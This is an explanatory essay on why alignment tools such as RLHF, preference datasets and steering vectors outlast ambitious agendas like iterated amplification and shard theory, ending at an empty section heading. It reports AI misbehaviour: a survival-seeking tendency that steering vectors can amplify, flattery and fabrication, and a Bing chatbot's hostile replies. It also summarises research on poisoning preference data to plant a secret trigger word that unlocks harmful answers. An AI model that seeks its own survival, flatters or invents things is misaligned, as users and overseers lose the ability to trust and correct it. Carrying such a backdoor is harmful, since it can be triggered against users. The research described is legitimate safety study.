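# Why portable tools and formal results outlast ambitious alignment agendas

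## What an alignment agenda is, and what it means for a result to outlast one

AI alignment is research aimed at making AI systems do what people intend. Paul Christiano (2018), in *Clarifying “AI Alignment”*, defines it narrowly, calling an AI system aligned with its operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants. He compares such a system to a human assistant who tries as hard as possible to do what an employer wants. The assistant may still misjudge what the right thing is, but the definition does not cover such failures of competence. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, use the term more broadly, for any technical work meant to stop AI systems from causing harm, especially catastrophic harm from very capable ones.

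Since the mid-2010s, researchers have proposed several programmes meant to solve the alignment problem outright. A number of them have lost their funding, their staff or their founders' confidence, or have turned to other aims. Some of the methods, theorems and datasets they produced have nevertheless stayed in use. It is harder than it seems to explain why these lasted and others didn't, partly because "stayed in use" can mean several things.

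### Agendas and what they produce

An alignment agenda is a research programme that proposes a way to make advanced AI do what people intend, together with the assumptions that the proposal depends on. A small example is unlearning, which tries to remove chosen knowledge or behaviour from a trained model. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) argues that if a model has learned something dangerous, such as virology or hacking, its developers could erase that knowledge for much less than the cost of retraining. The survey, which sorts the field's papers and posts by agenda, estimates that the equivalent of 10 to 50 full-time researchers work on unlearning.

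An agenda's core bet is the assumption its proposed solution can't work without. For unlearning, the bet is that the procedure really removes the knowledge, so that a little further training can't bring it back. Several papers that Arb Research lists under unlearning question this assumption.

An output is a separable product of the research: a method, a theorem, a dataset, an experimental setup or a piece of software. For example, OpenUnlearning is a software framework for running and comparing unlearning methods. Uptake is the use of an output by people outside the group that produced it. This would include a university laboratory testing its own new method in OpenUnlearning, but not the framework's developers doing the same. An output is portable if people can use it without accepting the core bet. OpenUnlearning is portable because a researcher who thinks that unlearning merely hides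 knowledge could use the framework to show this.

Most agendas need more than one assumption. Arb Research lists about ten for iterative alignment, its name for the usual practice at AI companies of adjusting a model by optimising its output. They include the assumptions that progress will be fairly smooth, that models will find it hard to deceive people at the first attempt, that they will learn roughly human concepts, and that training for wanted behaviour will also remove unwanted behaviour. Another surveyor might have listed five or twenty, and the number affects the arithmetic below.

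### Staying true, staying in use, and still doing the job

A theorem stays true whatever happens to the people who proved it. For example, the theorems of logical induction, a theory of how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them, would still be true if the research lost its funding. This kind of permanence is a minor achievement, because even a theorem that nobody reads has it.

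Staying in use is harder, but reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) has done it. RLHF trains a model against a reward learned from people's comparisons of its answers, and Dung and Mai describe it as a default ingredient in many pipelines for training language models.

An output can also keep serving its makers' original purpose, which continued use does not guarantee. The post *What just happened?*, by a researcher who joined OpenAI in 2021, argues that the engineering work on RLHF immediately separated from its developers' written proposals for supervising very capable AI. On that account, the method thrived without its original rationale. Something similar can happen to a whole way of thinking. In 2016 Christiano proposed studying how to align "prosaic" AI, meaning advanced AI built without fundamentally new ideas about intelligence. Looking back ten years later, Morgan S (2026)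 judged in *Prosaic AI alignment* that this had become more or less the field's standard outlook, "even if people forgot the original arguments".

An output has outlasted its agenda if people outside the founding group start or continue using it after the agenda has lost support or changed course. Earlier popularity does not count, because it doesn't show whether people would use the output without the agenda. Continued work by the founders does not count either, because they may be attached to the output. A former member who brings a method to a new employer is a borderline case, and new colleagues who adopt the method there are a clearer one. This test cannot yet be applied to an agenda that is still running.

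Outsiders can often apply the test themselves, by looking for papers that use a method or for software that includes it. But the test doesn't measure safety, so an output might pass because it makes products better while doing little for the problem that prompted the research.

### The arithmetic of partial failure

Suppose that an agenda's solution depends on five independent assumptions, each with a 70% chance of being true. The solution then works with probability 0.7⁵, or about 17%. A tool from the same agenda that needs only two of the assumptions works with probability 0.7², or 49%. If the agenda also yields a second tool that needs two of the other three, the chance that at least one tool works is 1 − 0.51², or about 74%. An agenda like this will probably fail even if nobody makes a mistake, but it is also quite likely to leave something useful behind.

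The weakest part of this argument is that it treats the assumptions as independent. Assumptions about future AI tend to depend on the same things, such as whether advanced systems turn out to resemble today's neural networks. For example, a favourable world, in which each assumption has a 90% chance of holding, might be as likely as an unfavourable one, in which each has a 50% chance. Each assumption would still be 70% likely overall, but the solution's chances would be nearly double what they would be if the assumptions were independent.

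| How the five assumptions are related | Solution that needs all five | Tool that needs two |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 17% | 49% |
| One partly shared cause, as above | 31% | 53% |
| All true together or all false together | 70% | 70% |
| Any relation at all | 0–70% | 40–70% |

When the five assumptions are either all true or all false, the tool has no advantage over the solution. In every row, the solution is never more likely to work than the tool, because the tool's two assumptions are among the solution's five.

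The sizes of the numbers deserve much less trust. Multiplying a string of middling probabilities has gone wrong before. The LessWrong article *Multiple stage fallacy* gives the example of a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015, Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination, gave him at most a 50% chance at each, and arrived at 2%. By late March, Trump had passed four of them. Silver's figures then implied at most a 25% chance of passing the remaining two, while prediction markets put Trump's chance of winning the nomination at 75%.

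According to the article, estimates for later stages have to assume that the earlier ones went well, and some stages may be avoidable. The article also notes that a motivated sceptic can drive any estimate towards zero by listing more stages. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early alignment researcher whom the article quotes, advises against using the method at all.

Each lesson also applies to agendas. If one of the five assumptions has an independent fallback that is also 70% likely, the solution's chances rise from 17% to 22%. Researchers also revise their plans when an assumption starts to look doubtful, which a fixed list ignores. The 17% is therefore only an illustration, and no conclusion should depend on it. The ordering of tool and solution is more reliable, at least where the tool's assumptions really are a subset of the agenda's. A tool that adds its own assumptions, such as that a laboratory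 result will hold for larger models, could be the worse bet.

The calculation also treats the solution as all or nothing. Dung and Mai call this the unitary model of AI safety, in which researchers look for one extremely dependable technique and count anything less as a failure. They prefer defence in depth, the engineering practice of stacking several protections so that an accident happens only if all of them fail at once. In their example, a single technique that fails one time in a hundred leaves a 1% risk. Ten techniques that each fail one time in ten leave a risk of one in ten billion if their failures are independent, but 10% if they all fail under the same conditions.

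A partly successful agenda can still be useful alongside other protections. A technique with a 17% chance of working offers poor protection on its own. Adding it to existing protections that fail 10% of the time would cut the risk to 8.3% if its failures were independent of theirs, but would not reduce the risk at all if it worked only where they already did. Similarly, a technique that works up to some level of AI capability and then breaks down has failed as a solution, but may still be worth having for some years.

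Dung and Mai describe their comparison of seven techniques as exploratory, but it suggests that the overlap is a real problem. RLHF and two other easily adopted techniques, all of which build on the standard way of training language models, shared almost all of the weaknesses considered. Using several such techniques may therefore give less protection than their number suggests.

### Modularity, legibility and adoption cost

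The arithmetic gives a reason to expect that something will survive most failed agendas, but it does not show which outputs will, since many things that work go unused. Three properties of an output might determine whether it survives. Because they are easy to confuse, each needs a prediction that the other two do not share.

Modularity is the degree to which an output works without the rest of its agenda. Herbert Simon, an economist and early AI researcher, gave the classic account of why this helps things survive in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962). He described two watchmakers whose customers keep interrupting them. Tempus assembles each watch from a thousand individual parts, and it falls to pieces whenever he puts it down. Hora makes 111 stable sub-assemblies of ten parts each, so when he is interrupted he loses only the one he is working on. Simon estimated that, with a 1% chance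 of interruption at each part, Tempus would need about four thousand times as long per watch. *Simons Watchmakers and the Future of Courseware* (2016) reproduces the passage. According to reading questions from MIT, the computer scientist Nancy Lynch noticed that the calculation is faulty, though the answer is off by only a factor of two. A research programme is interrupted when a funder withdraws or a team is closed, and what remains is the finished outputs that work on their own.

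Modularity should also help an output spread beyond the group that produced it. Sorenson, Rivkin and Fleming (2006) argue in *Complexity, networks and knowledge flow* that simple knowledge reaches strangers as readily as colleagues, because strangers can fill in the gaps by trial and error. Complex knowledge, whose pieces depend heavily on one another, spreads poorly even within the circle where it began.

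If modularity determines which of an agenda's outputs last, the outputs that rely on its core bet should lose users once researchers stop believing the bet, while the rest should keep theirs, even if both kinds are equally clear and inexpensive to run. Legibility and cost don't explain a loss at that moment, because discrediting the bet doesn't make an output harder to understand or more expensive to run.

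Legibility is how easily mainstream machine-learning researchers can understand an output and judge it by their own standards. People who do not share an agenda's worries still have to decide whether its products are any good. A benchmark score lets them do so, as does a proof in an established branch of mathematics, and either gives a doctoral student something to publish. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, has made this part of its strategy. Its alignment team plans to take promising agendas apart, find the gaps, and recast many of them as "well-defined subproblems within existing fields" such as theoretical computer science. (The plan relies on modularity too, since a subproblem has to make sense alone.)

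The distinctive prediction here is that uptake should rise if someone redescribes an output in familiar vocabulary, or attaches it to a benchmark people already use, even though the output needs the same assumptions and resources as before. Arb Research admits, however, that its survey mostly captures "legible work on legible problems", meaning things one can already write a paper about. Any tally of uptake from published work will have the same bias and will tend to make legibility look more important than it is.

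Adoption cost is the time, computing power, data and training that a user needs. Dung and Mai use the term "safety tax" for what developers give up to make a system safe, which is often performance. They note that developers can add RLHF to other kinds of training at moderate expense. Iterated amplification, in which a person breaks each hard task into easier ones for weaker AI systems to solve, is much more expensive. Dung and Mai know of no leading system trained that way, which they attribute to the cost of having a human divide up every task. If adoption cost is the main factor, uptake should jump when it falls, for example when someone releases free code, a ready-trained model or a cheaper variant, even if the output is no easier to understand and no less dependent on its agenda. Until then, most users should be organisations with large budgets.

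In practice the three properties often occur together. A self-contained tool tends to be easy to use, since nobody has to build the rest of the agenda to run it. The weeks a newcomer spends learning an unfamiliar theory could count against either legibility or ease of use. Here, legibility covers what it takes to judge an output, and ease of use covers what it takes to use it after that. Because the properties often occur together, the informative cases are those that have one but lack another, such as a proof that any specialist can check in an afternoon but whose procedure would need an impossible amount of computing to run.

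Commercial demand could make all of these predictions wrong. Dung and Mai point out that RLHF also makes models more helpful, which companies want for reasons unrelated to catastrophic risk. A company with that motive may accept a method that is expensive, obscure and hard to separate from other work.

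## Learning from human feedback, and the amplification agenda behind it

RLHF is probably the most widely used product of any alignment agenda, though commercial demand alone might explain its success. Paul Christiano, who led much of the work at OpenAI, intended it as a first step towards iterated amplification, a plan for training AI on questions too hard for any one person to judge.

### Iterated amplification

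Training a model requires some signal of which behaviour is better. A program can provide it for Go by checking who won, and people can provide it for labelling photographs. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) is about tasks where neither a program nor a person can provide it. One of its examples is choosing between two designs for a public transport system. Nobody can take in all the relevant information, and data on how the designs perform would not arrive for ten years.

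In their method, the person splits the question into easier ones, such as which design costs less and what could go wrong with each, and asks copies of the current model to answer them. The person then combines those answers to answer the original question. The researchers train the model to give that final answer without the intermediate steps. Copies of the improved model then assist the person, who can now answer slightly harder questions, and the cycle repeats.

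*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes the simplest version of amplification as a single operation, Amp(M), in which a human answers a question with access to a model M. Training repeatedly pushes M to imitate Amp(M). Many of the proposals build on this idea.

At first the model answers at random, so the person is effectively working alone. The model learns to answer simple questions first, then questions that need one round of splitting, and so on. If all goes well, it eventually approximates what an enormous team of copies of the person would conclude. To save the person's time, a second model learns to predict how the person splits questions and combines answers, and replaces the person in producing the training data.

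Amplification depends on people being able to break hard judgements into easier ones. The splitting can be inefficient, because the model still has something to learn from if ten copies together do 10% better than one. Christiano and his co-authors point out that human organisations often outperform individuals, even though they have to manage office politics and conflicting interests, which copies of a model would not have. But some judgements may depend on seeing the whole problem at once, in which case answering the easier pieces would not help.

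Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five toy problems. In one, the model sees a rule for shuffling 64 items and must work out where an item ends up after a given number of shuffles. To find its position after 20 shuffles, one can ask where it is after 10, and then where an item in that position goes after another 10. The method learned all five problems almost as quickly as ordinary training on correct answers, but used about twice as much computation per question. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 demonstrations of how to split a question into smaller ones, whereas ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers.

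A hand-written program split up the tasks in place of a person. The experiments showed that the training loop can be stable. As the paper acknowledges, they did not show whether people can split up interesting real-world tasks.

### Why RLHF came first

Amplification has to learn from human judgements, each of which takes up a person's time. Christiano recalls in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023) that most of the machine-learning researchers he talked to before 2017, and many alignment researchers, thought it impractical to train AI this way, so they had little interest in the deeper problems he hoped amplification would solve.

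RLHF was the simplest way to show that they were wrong. It relies on judgements people make without the model's help, so it works only where people can tell which of two answers is better. Christiano expected it to struggle on harder tasks, and he worked on it partly to get others interested in fixing that. He planned to have a prototype of amplification running on language models around the end of 2018, a schedule he later called about 2.5 times too optimistic.

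Christiano wrote this account while defending his work against critics, but an earlier paper supports it. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) were particularly interested in tasks where people can't easily evaluate a model's output. They suggested training AI to help with the evaluation as one approach, citing the amplification paper.

RLHF does not depend on amplification's central assumption that hard judgements can be split up. Someone who rejects this assumption can still ask people which of two summaries they prefer.

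### How RLHF works

RLHF starts with a language model trained to predict text. Developers usually fine-tune it on examples of good answers written by people. They then have it write two answers to the same request and ask a person which is better. People find it easier to be consistent when comparing answers than when scoring them.

Next, the developers train a second network, the reward model, to give each answer a score that fits people's choices. The link between scores and choices is a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

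P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))]

Here r(A) is the reward model's score for answer A. Only the difference between the two scores matters, as with Elo ratings in chess.

Suppose the reward model gives a score of 1.5 to a clear explanation of how vaccines work and 0.5 to a vague one. The formula predicts that a person will prefer the clear one with probability 4.48 / (4.48 + 1.65), or 73%. Training adjusts the network to reduce its loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave the person's choice. If the person picks the clear explanation, the loss is 0.31, and training moves the scores slightly further apart. If the person picks the vague one, the loss is 1.31, and training moves the scores closer together, with a push almost three times as strong.

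Finally, the developers train the language model by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. The model writes answers and becomes more likely to write the kind that score well. The aim is to maximise the average of

r(x, y) − β ln[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]

where x is the request and y the answer. The model now gives that answer the probability π(y | x), and before this stage it gave the answer the probability π₀(y | x). Averaged over the model's answers, the second term is β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. It is therefore known as the KL penalty, and the constant β sets its strength.

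In the vaccine example, let β be 0.2. If training has made the clear explanation four times as likely as it was, the penalty is 0.2 × ln 4, or about 0.28, which leaves a net reward of 1.22. If training has made it 148 times as likely, the penalty is about 1.0 and the net reward is 0.5. The vague explanation would have the same net reward at its original probability, so the model gains nothing by favouring the clear one further.

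Developers need the penalty because the reward model only approximates what people want. Stiennon and colleagues explain that the penalty keeps the model's answers similar to those the reward model was trained on and preserves some variety. When they optimised progressively harder against one reward model, the summaries got better at first and then worse, until the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with people's preferences.

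### From Atari games to InstructGPT

Before the method was applied to language, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used it on simulated robots and Atari games. People watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and chose the one that looked better. Earlier researchers had tried the same basic approach on simpler problems, and the paper's contribution was to make it work with modern neural networks.

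On eight robot tasks, 700 comparisons were enough to nearly match training on the tasks' real scoring rules. Results on seven Atari games were more mixed, even with 5,500 comparisons. The system beat ordinary training at the driving game Enduro, because people tended to reward any progress towards passing other cars. It never got past the first level of Q*bert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing.

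The best-known result is a backflip by a simulated one-legged robot. People can recognise a backflip, but it isn't clear how to write a scoring rule for one. The researchers taught the robot to do repeated backflips in less than an hour, using 900 human comparisons.

The comparisons had to continue throughout training. When the researchers collected them only at the start, one system learned to avoid losing points at Pong but not to score them, which led to extremely long rallies.

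These experiments answered the objection about cost, at least for behaviour that anyone can judge at a glance. People gave feedback on less than 1% of what the systems did. For an Atari game, Christiano and colleagues estimated that five hours of labelling would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, and the computing about $25. The experiments also used standard benchmarks, so researchers with no interest in alignment could judge the results.

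Learning from human feedback took longer to work for language. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), labellers preferred the model's summaries to human-written ones, but not to the article's first three sentences. According to Stiennon and colleagues, those labellers had not been judging what the researchers wanted them to judge. In their own project, Stiennon and colleagues gave labellers detailed instructions and regular feedback. People then preferred the summaries of a model trained on these labellers' judgments, with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), to human-written ones 61% of the time. The figure was 43% for a model ten times larger that had learned only from examples.

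Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, moved on to the kinds of request OpenAI's customers were sending. About 40 contracted labellers wrote example answers for GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model, and ranked models' answers four to nine at a time, which gave 6 to 36 comparisons per request. Labellers preferred the resulting system, InstructGPT, to GPT-3 85% of the time. They even preferred a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to GPT-3 with 175 billion.

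The reinforcement learning for the largest version took less than 2% of the computation that had gone into GPT-3. It made the model worse at some standard tests, but the researchers recovered most of the loss by mixing in some of the original text-prediction training. They warned that developers might not adopt a technique that reduced performance too much.

InstructGPT was far from safe. It usually followed instructions even when the result could be harmful, and it produced more toxic text than GPT-3 when asked to. It had also learned the preferences of one group of contractors, who agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues nevertheless described RLHF as an important building block in several proposals for aligning superhuman systems, including amplification.

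### The comparisons as a dataset

Comparisons were expensive to collect, so publishing them saved other researchers a great deal of work. Stiennon and colleagues released 64,832 comparisons of summaries, and their training set had taken thousands of hours to label. In 2022 Anthropic, a company founded by former OpenAI staff, released about 170,000 comparisons of replies in conversations. Some workers had asked a model for help and chosen the more helpful of two replies, while others had tried to provoke harmful replies and marked the worse of the two.

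Anthropic intended the data for training reward models, and warned against training chatbots to imitate it. In 2023, Meta mixed it with over a million comparisons of its own to train the reward models for Llama 2. Other researchers used it for different purposes. Javier Rando and Florian Tramèr of ETH Zurich altered part of it to show that a dishonest labeller could plant a secret word that would unlock harmful answers. A group at Stanford used Anthropic's and OpenAI's comparisons to test a replacement for the reinforcement learning in RLHF.

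None of these users had to accept amplification's core bet, or even think that RLHF was a good idea. In this respect, a dataset is more portable than the method it was collected for.

### What became of amplification

OpenAI made one substantial attempt to combine RLHF with amplification. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) divided novels into short passages and trained a model to summarise each one. The model then summarised groups of summaries, repeating this until it had summarised the whole book. Labellers could judge each step without reading the book, whereas a judgement based on the whole book would have cost over 50 times as much.

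About 5% of the summaries were as good as human-written ones, but many left out important details or missed the wider context. The project also tested only part of the core bet. A fixed rule divided up the text, so nobody had to work out which smaller questions would help with a larger one, which is the difficult part of a problem like the transport system.

Until mid-2017 Christiano thought that something like the original scheme might work without many big changes, but by early 2018 he believed that it needed more fundamental ingredients. One difficulty was with judgements that rest on patterns in a very large body of data, such as how best to translate a phrase. The intermediate results that would justify such a judgement may be too large for a model to memorise and too laborious to work out afresh. He left OpenAI at the start of 2021 to return to theory, but denied that he left because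 the algorithms weren't ready.

Ought, a non-profit, tested the core assumption with human participants. By late 2019, more than 60 participants were working a combined total of over 150 hours a week. In one set of experiments, they judged arguments piece by piece. They caught some bad arguments by finding an implausible step, but they often disagreed about whether a step was valid, even in arguments with no more than five steps. *Ought's theory of change* describes a later project, the research assistant Elicit, which Ought built from steps that people could understand and supervise.

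Little public evidence shows how these results affected opinion. The forum post *Have people given up on iterated distillation and amplification?*, which attracted no replies, reports that Ought became largely inactive and that its failure made many people pessimistic. The post also notes that Ought wanted people to finish each piece quickly, which amplification does not require, so the failure might not count against amplification itself.

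The idea of splitting hard evaluations into smaller ones has survived better than the training scheme. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) lists amplification among existing proposals for supervising AI that is more capable than its overseers. Arb Research found an "amplified oversight" team at Google DeepMind in 2025, though the phrase now covers many ways of using AI to extend human judgement.

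Researchers also continue to test the agenda's central assumption. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) describes a study in which people or models delegated parts of an evaluation. Delegation helped with factual questions and reading comprehension, but failed completely at detecting deception. Answers to the smaller questions showed what a conversation was about, but not whether the AI was behaving suspiciously. This is a serious problem for an alignment agenda, because detecting deception is one of the judgements people most need help with.

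### RLHF in 2026

Researchers have since replaced several parts of RLHF. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues at Stanford introduced in 2023, does without a separate reward model. It relies on a mathematical property of the objective above. For the model that maximises this objective, the difference between the scores of two answers to the same request is

r(A) − r(B) = β ln[π(A) / π₀(A)] − β ln[π(B) / π₀(B)]

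DPO puts the right-hand side into the Bradley–Terry formula and fits the language model directly to people's choices. In the vaccine example, suppose training has raised the odds of the clear explanation against the vague one by a factor of 148. The model's implicit score for the clear one is then higher by 0.2 × ln 148, or 1 point, so it predicts that 73% of people will prefer it, as the reward model did.

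DPO is much simpler to run because it involves no trial and error. Within months, the software company Hugging Face used it to train Zephyr, a small chatbot. This fits the prediction about ease of adoption, although many groups were building chatbots in 2023 for other reasons.

AI feedback uses a model in place of human labellers. In Anthropic's version, constitutional AI, the model compares answers against written principles. The original 2022 version used the model's comparisons for harmlessness and kept human comparisons for helpfulness. As in amplification, the AI helps supply its own training signal, but nobody has to split a question into parts.

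Training on checkable rewards does not need human preferences. A program checks whether a mathematical answer is correct or whether code passes its tests, and the model learns from the result. The Chinese company DeepSeek made the approach famous in January 2025 with its reasoning model R1, though R1's training also used learned reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness.

| Method | What judges the answers | Separate reward model? |
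|---|---|---|
| RLHF | People's comparisons | Yes |
| DPO | Comparisons by people or AI | No |
| AI feedback | AI comparisons, often guided by written principles | Usually |
| Checkable rewards | A program or a known answer | No |

In 2026 the original form of RLHF is therefore one of several methods, and developers often combine them. The leading companies publish too little about their training for outsiders to know how much each method contributes. Parts of RLHF also survive in its successors. DPO, for example, keeps the comparisons, the Bradley–Terry formula and the KL penalty, and drops only the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning step.

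Checkable rewards also remove some of the need for amplification, because a program can confirm that a long calculation is right even if no person could follow it. The problem Christiano started with remains for questions that no program can check, such as which transport system a city should build.

### The dispute over RLHF's effect

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, thinks that RLHF did harm by speeding up commercial AI. In the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, he argued that RLHF was almost the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. He guessed that ChatGPT had done as much for AI capabilities as $10 billion of extra investment, and he credited at least half of its impact to RLHF. He also doubted that others would soon have done the same work, because among companies focused on capabilities, only Anthropic had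 its own RLHF system, and many of its staff came from OpenAI.

Christiano replied that someone would certainly have developed RLHF once it mattered commercially. He said John Schulman, whose team he believed had built ChatGPT, already specialised in reinforcement learning and would have done this or something equally good. Christiano also thought RLHF had contributed less to ChatGPT's success than its conversational format and ease of access, which suddenly showed the public how far language models had come. He thought training on good example conversations would have had a very similar effect.

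Some evidence comes from two earlier OpenAI models. The first, text-davinci-002, learned by imitating answers that people had rated highly, while the second, text-davinci-003, had full RLHF. Comparisons Christiano had seen suggested a real but modest difference. But both models learned from human ratings, so the difference shows at most what reinforcement learning added, and the effect of human feedback as a whole could have been much larger.

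Habryka found a more favourable example in February 2023, when Microsoft released a Bing chatbot that became notorious for its hostile replies. It had apparently not been trained with RLHF, and he called it economically unviable. But the claim about its training was an outsider's guess, and another commenter thought Microsoft had just trained it badly, since it repeated itself more than other models without RLHF. Another suggestion in the discussion could reconcile the two sides. RLHF might do little to improve the average answer but much more to prevent terrible ones, which companies particularly want to avoid.

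Habryka and Christiano disagreed less about money than it first appeared. Habryka was counting all investment in AI, which he put at $200–500 billion a year, and Christiano was willing to accept that ChatGPT had added 2–5% to that. They disagreed more about the effect on timelines. Christiano estimated that withholding ChatGPT would have delayed very powerful AI by 1–4 weeks, while Habryka thought 8–16 weeks more likely. These estimates are for ChatGPT as a whole, and RLHF accounts for only part of the effect. Christiano guessed that all his own work on RLHF and language models between 2017 and 2020 had brought very powerful AI closer by a few days.

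If others would soon have developed RLHF anyway, Christiano's work did little harm but gave alignment researchers only a head start. He thinks the head start was worth having, because more ambitious proposals build on RLHF. He concedes that most of the follow-up methods worked poorly on GPT-3. He had expected debate and decomposition to give interesting results with one of its smaller versions, and was wrong by about two orders of magnitude. The argument against his work he finds most compelling is that researchers could have waited for others to build RLHF and meanwhile pursued ideas better suited to small models.

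## Steering vectors, and shard theory

RLHF rewards a model for answers that people like, but this leaves open what goals the training gives the model. Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed shard theory in 2022 as an answer, first for people and then for AI. The theory stalled within a year. Turner's group then developed steering vectors, which change a model's behaviour without retraining it. Many researchers with no interest in shard theory now use these vectors.

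### What shard theory claimed

Pope and Turner thought that learning from reward does not lead people to pursue reward itself, and probably does not lead AI systems to do so either. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Berkeley centre where Turner was working, gives the example of someone who sees a friend smile. The brain's reward system then strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to spend time with the friend or to tell a joke. If this happens often enough, the person develops a tendency that influences decisions in similar situations. Pope and Turner called such an influence a shard, and thought that a person's values consist of many shards.

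Shard theory's main example is a baby who likes juice. The taste of sugar strengthens the baby's habit of grabbing any juice in front of it. If the baby then happens to turn round, sees some juice and drinks it, this strengthens the habit of turning round when it believes there is juice behind it. These habits form a juice shard, which now depends on the baby's beliefs as well as on what it can see. Once the baby can plan, the juice shard "bids" for plans that lead to juice, in competition with shards for toys or for company.

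Many alignment researchers divide their problem into writing a reward that captures what people want and making sure the AI pursues it. Shard theorists considered both parts unnecessarily hard. If reinforcement shapes values predictably, developers could choose a sequence of rewards that produces strong shards of concern for people, even if no single reward captures human welfare. The AI's mix of values would not have to be perfect, because the stronger these shards were, the more weight the AI would give human welfare in its decisions. Turner sketched such a training programme for a simplified case, an AI that reliably cares about diamonds.

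The agenda therefore depended mainly on people learning to predict, and so choose, the values that a course of training will produce. A sympathetic but sceptical review in December 2022 found no precise definition of a shard and no procedure for finding one in a network. The theory also claimed that an AI's final values depend heavily on the order of its early experiences, and that shards capable of strategic planning would gradually take control from the rest. Both effects would make the AI's values harder to predict and choose, and the second could bring back the single-minded AI that the theory was supposed to replace.

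### The cheese vector

Turner's group looked for shards in a small network that other researchers had trained to guide a mouse through mazes. During training, the cheese was always near the top-right corner. When the cheese was placed elsewhere after training, the mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner.

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, examined about 5,000 mazes in which the mouse had to choose between the cheese and the top-right corner. Always guessing "cheese" would have been right 71.4% of the time, while a simple statistical model that used three distances, such as how far the cheese was from the fork in the path, was right 82.4% of the time. The mouse's choice therefore depended partly on its situation, as shard theory predicts. But this is weak support, since many other theories would also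 predict that nearby cheese is more attractive.

The group then changed the network's behaviour by editing its activations, the numbers that each layer of a neural network computes and passes to the next. In a layer about halfway through the network, the researchers found 11 grids of activations that tracked the position of the cheese. Raising one of the layer's 32,768 activations often sent the mouse to the corresponding part of the maze.

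The "cheese vector" is the difference between the network's activations on a maze with the cheese and on the same maze without it. Over 100 mazes, subtracting this vector from the activations while the network was choosing the mouse's moves made the mouse much less likely to head for the cheese, and it often behaved as if the cheese were not there.

Adding the cheese vector, however, did not make the mouse any keener on cheese. A similar vector for the top-right corner worked when added but not when subtracted. Each vector therefore worked in only one direction, although the arithmetic suggests that both should work. Turner was still impressed. After seeing the technique work on only a few mazes, he wrote down a 60% chance that it would be a big deal for language models.

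### Steering a language model

Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, tried the same idea on GPT-2-XL, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. They ran the model on "Love" and on "Hate" and subtracted one set of activations from the other at a single layer. They then added a multiple of the difference while the model continued a different text. Given "I hate you because", the unsteered model wrote an insult and the steered model wrote a declaration of love. With a vector for weddings, the model used wedding-related words more than 90% of the time, compared with about 2% without it.

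The effects were smaller on a standard test of toxic language. For Meta's OPT model, the average toxicity score fell from 0.134 to 0.112, but the text also became less fluent. For the newer Llama 3, the score fell only from 0.114 to 0.108.

Two prompts can differ in many ways besides the intended one. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, reduced this problem by using hundreds of pairs. Both prompts in a pair contain the same multiple-choice question, but one ends with the answer that shows the behaviour and the other with the answer that does not. The steering vector v is the average difference between them at one layer:

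v = average of (a⁺ − a⁻)

Here a⁺ stands for the activations with the first answer and a⁻ for those with the second. When the model later writes a reply, the researchers replace its activations a at that layer with

a′ = a + αv

The multiplier α sets the strength, and a negative value suppresses the behaviour.

Suppose that a layer had only two activations and that a researcher wanted a vector for flattery.

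| | Flattering answer | Frank answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | (3, 1) | (1, 2) | (2, −1) |
| Question 2 | (5, 4) | (1, 3) | (4, 1) |
| Average | (4, 2.5) | (1, 2.5) | (3, 0) |

The flattery vector is (3, 0). The differences in the second activation have opposite signs for the two questions, so they cancel out in the average. A vector computed from the first question alone would have included that question's difference.

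To make the model franker, the researcher sets α to −1. Activations of (4, 5) become (1, 5), and the later layers use these new values. The first number now matches the average for frank answers, while the second, which might relate to the topic, is unchanged.

If the model was already being frank, with activations of (1, 5), the same subtraction gives (−2, 5), which is unlike any of the examples. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) calls this a major limitation of the method. The method makes the same change however much of the behaviour is already present, so the multiplier does not fully determine the result.

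Panickssery and colleagues tested seven behaviours on two Llama 2 chat models, using 50 new questions for each behaviour. The table gives the average probability that the larger model assigned to the answer showing the behaviour.

| Behaviour | Vector subtracted | No steering | Vector added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting correction | 45% | 57% | 83% |
| Making things up | 42% | 54% | 78% |
| Wanting to survive | 28% | 35% | 63% |
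| Flattery | 56% | 63% | 60% |

Flattery was the exception, since adding the vector slightly reduced it. Steering usually had an effect even when the model already had written instructions to show or avoid the behaviour. Scores on a general knowledge test hardly changed, but larger multipliers made the model's writing worse.

Making a steering vector took less than five minutes on one graphics processor, while fine-tuning the smaller model on 1,000 examples took ten minutes on two. Steering needed less compute, but at this scale the saving would have been too small to matter to most laboratories.

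### The audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5

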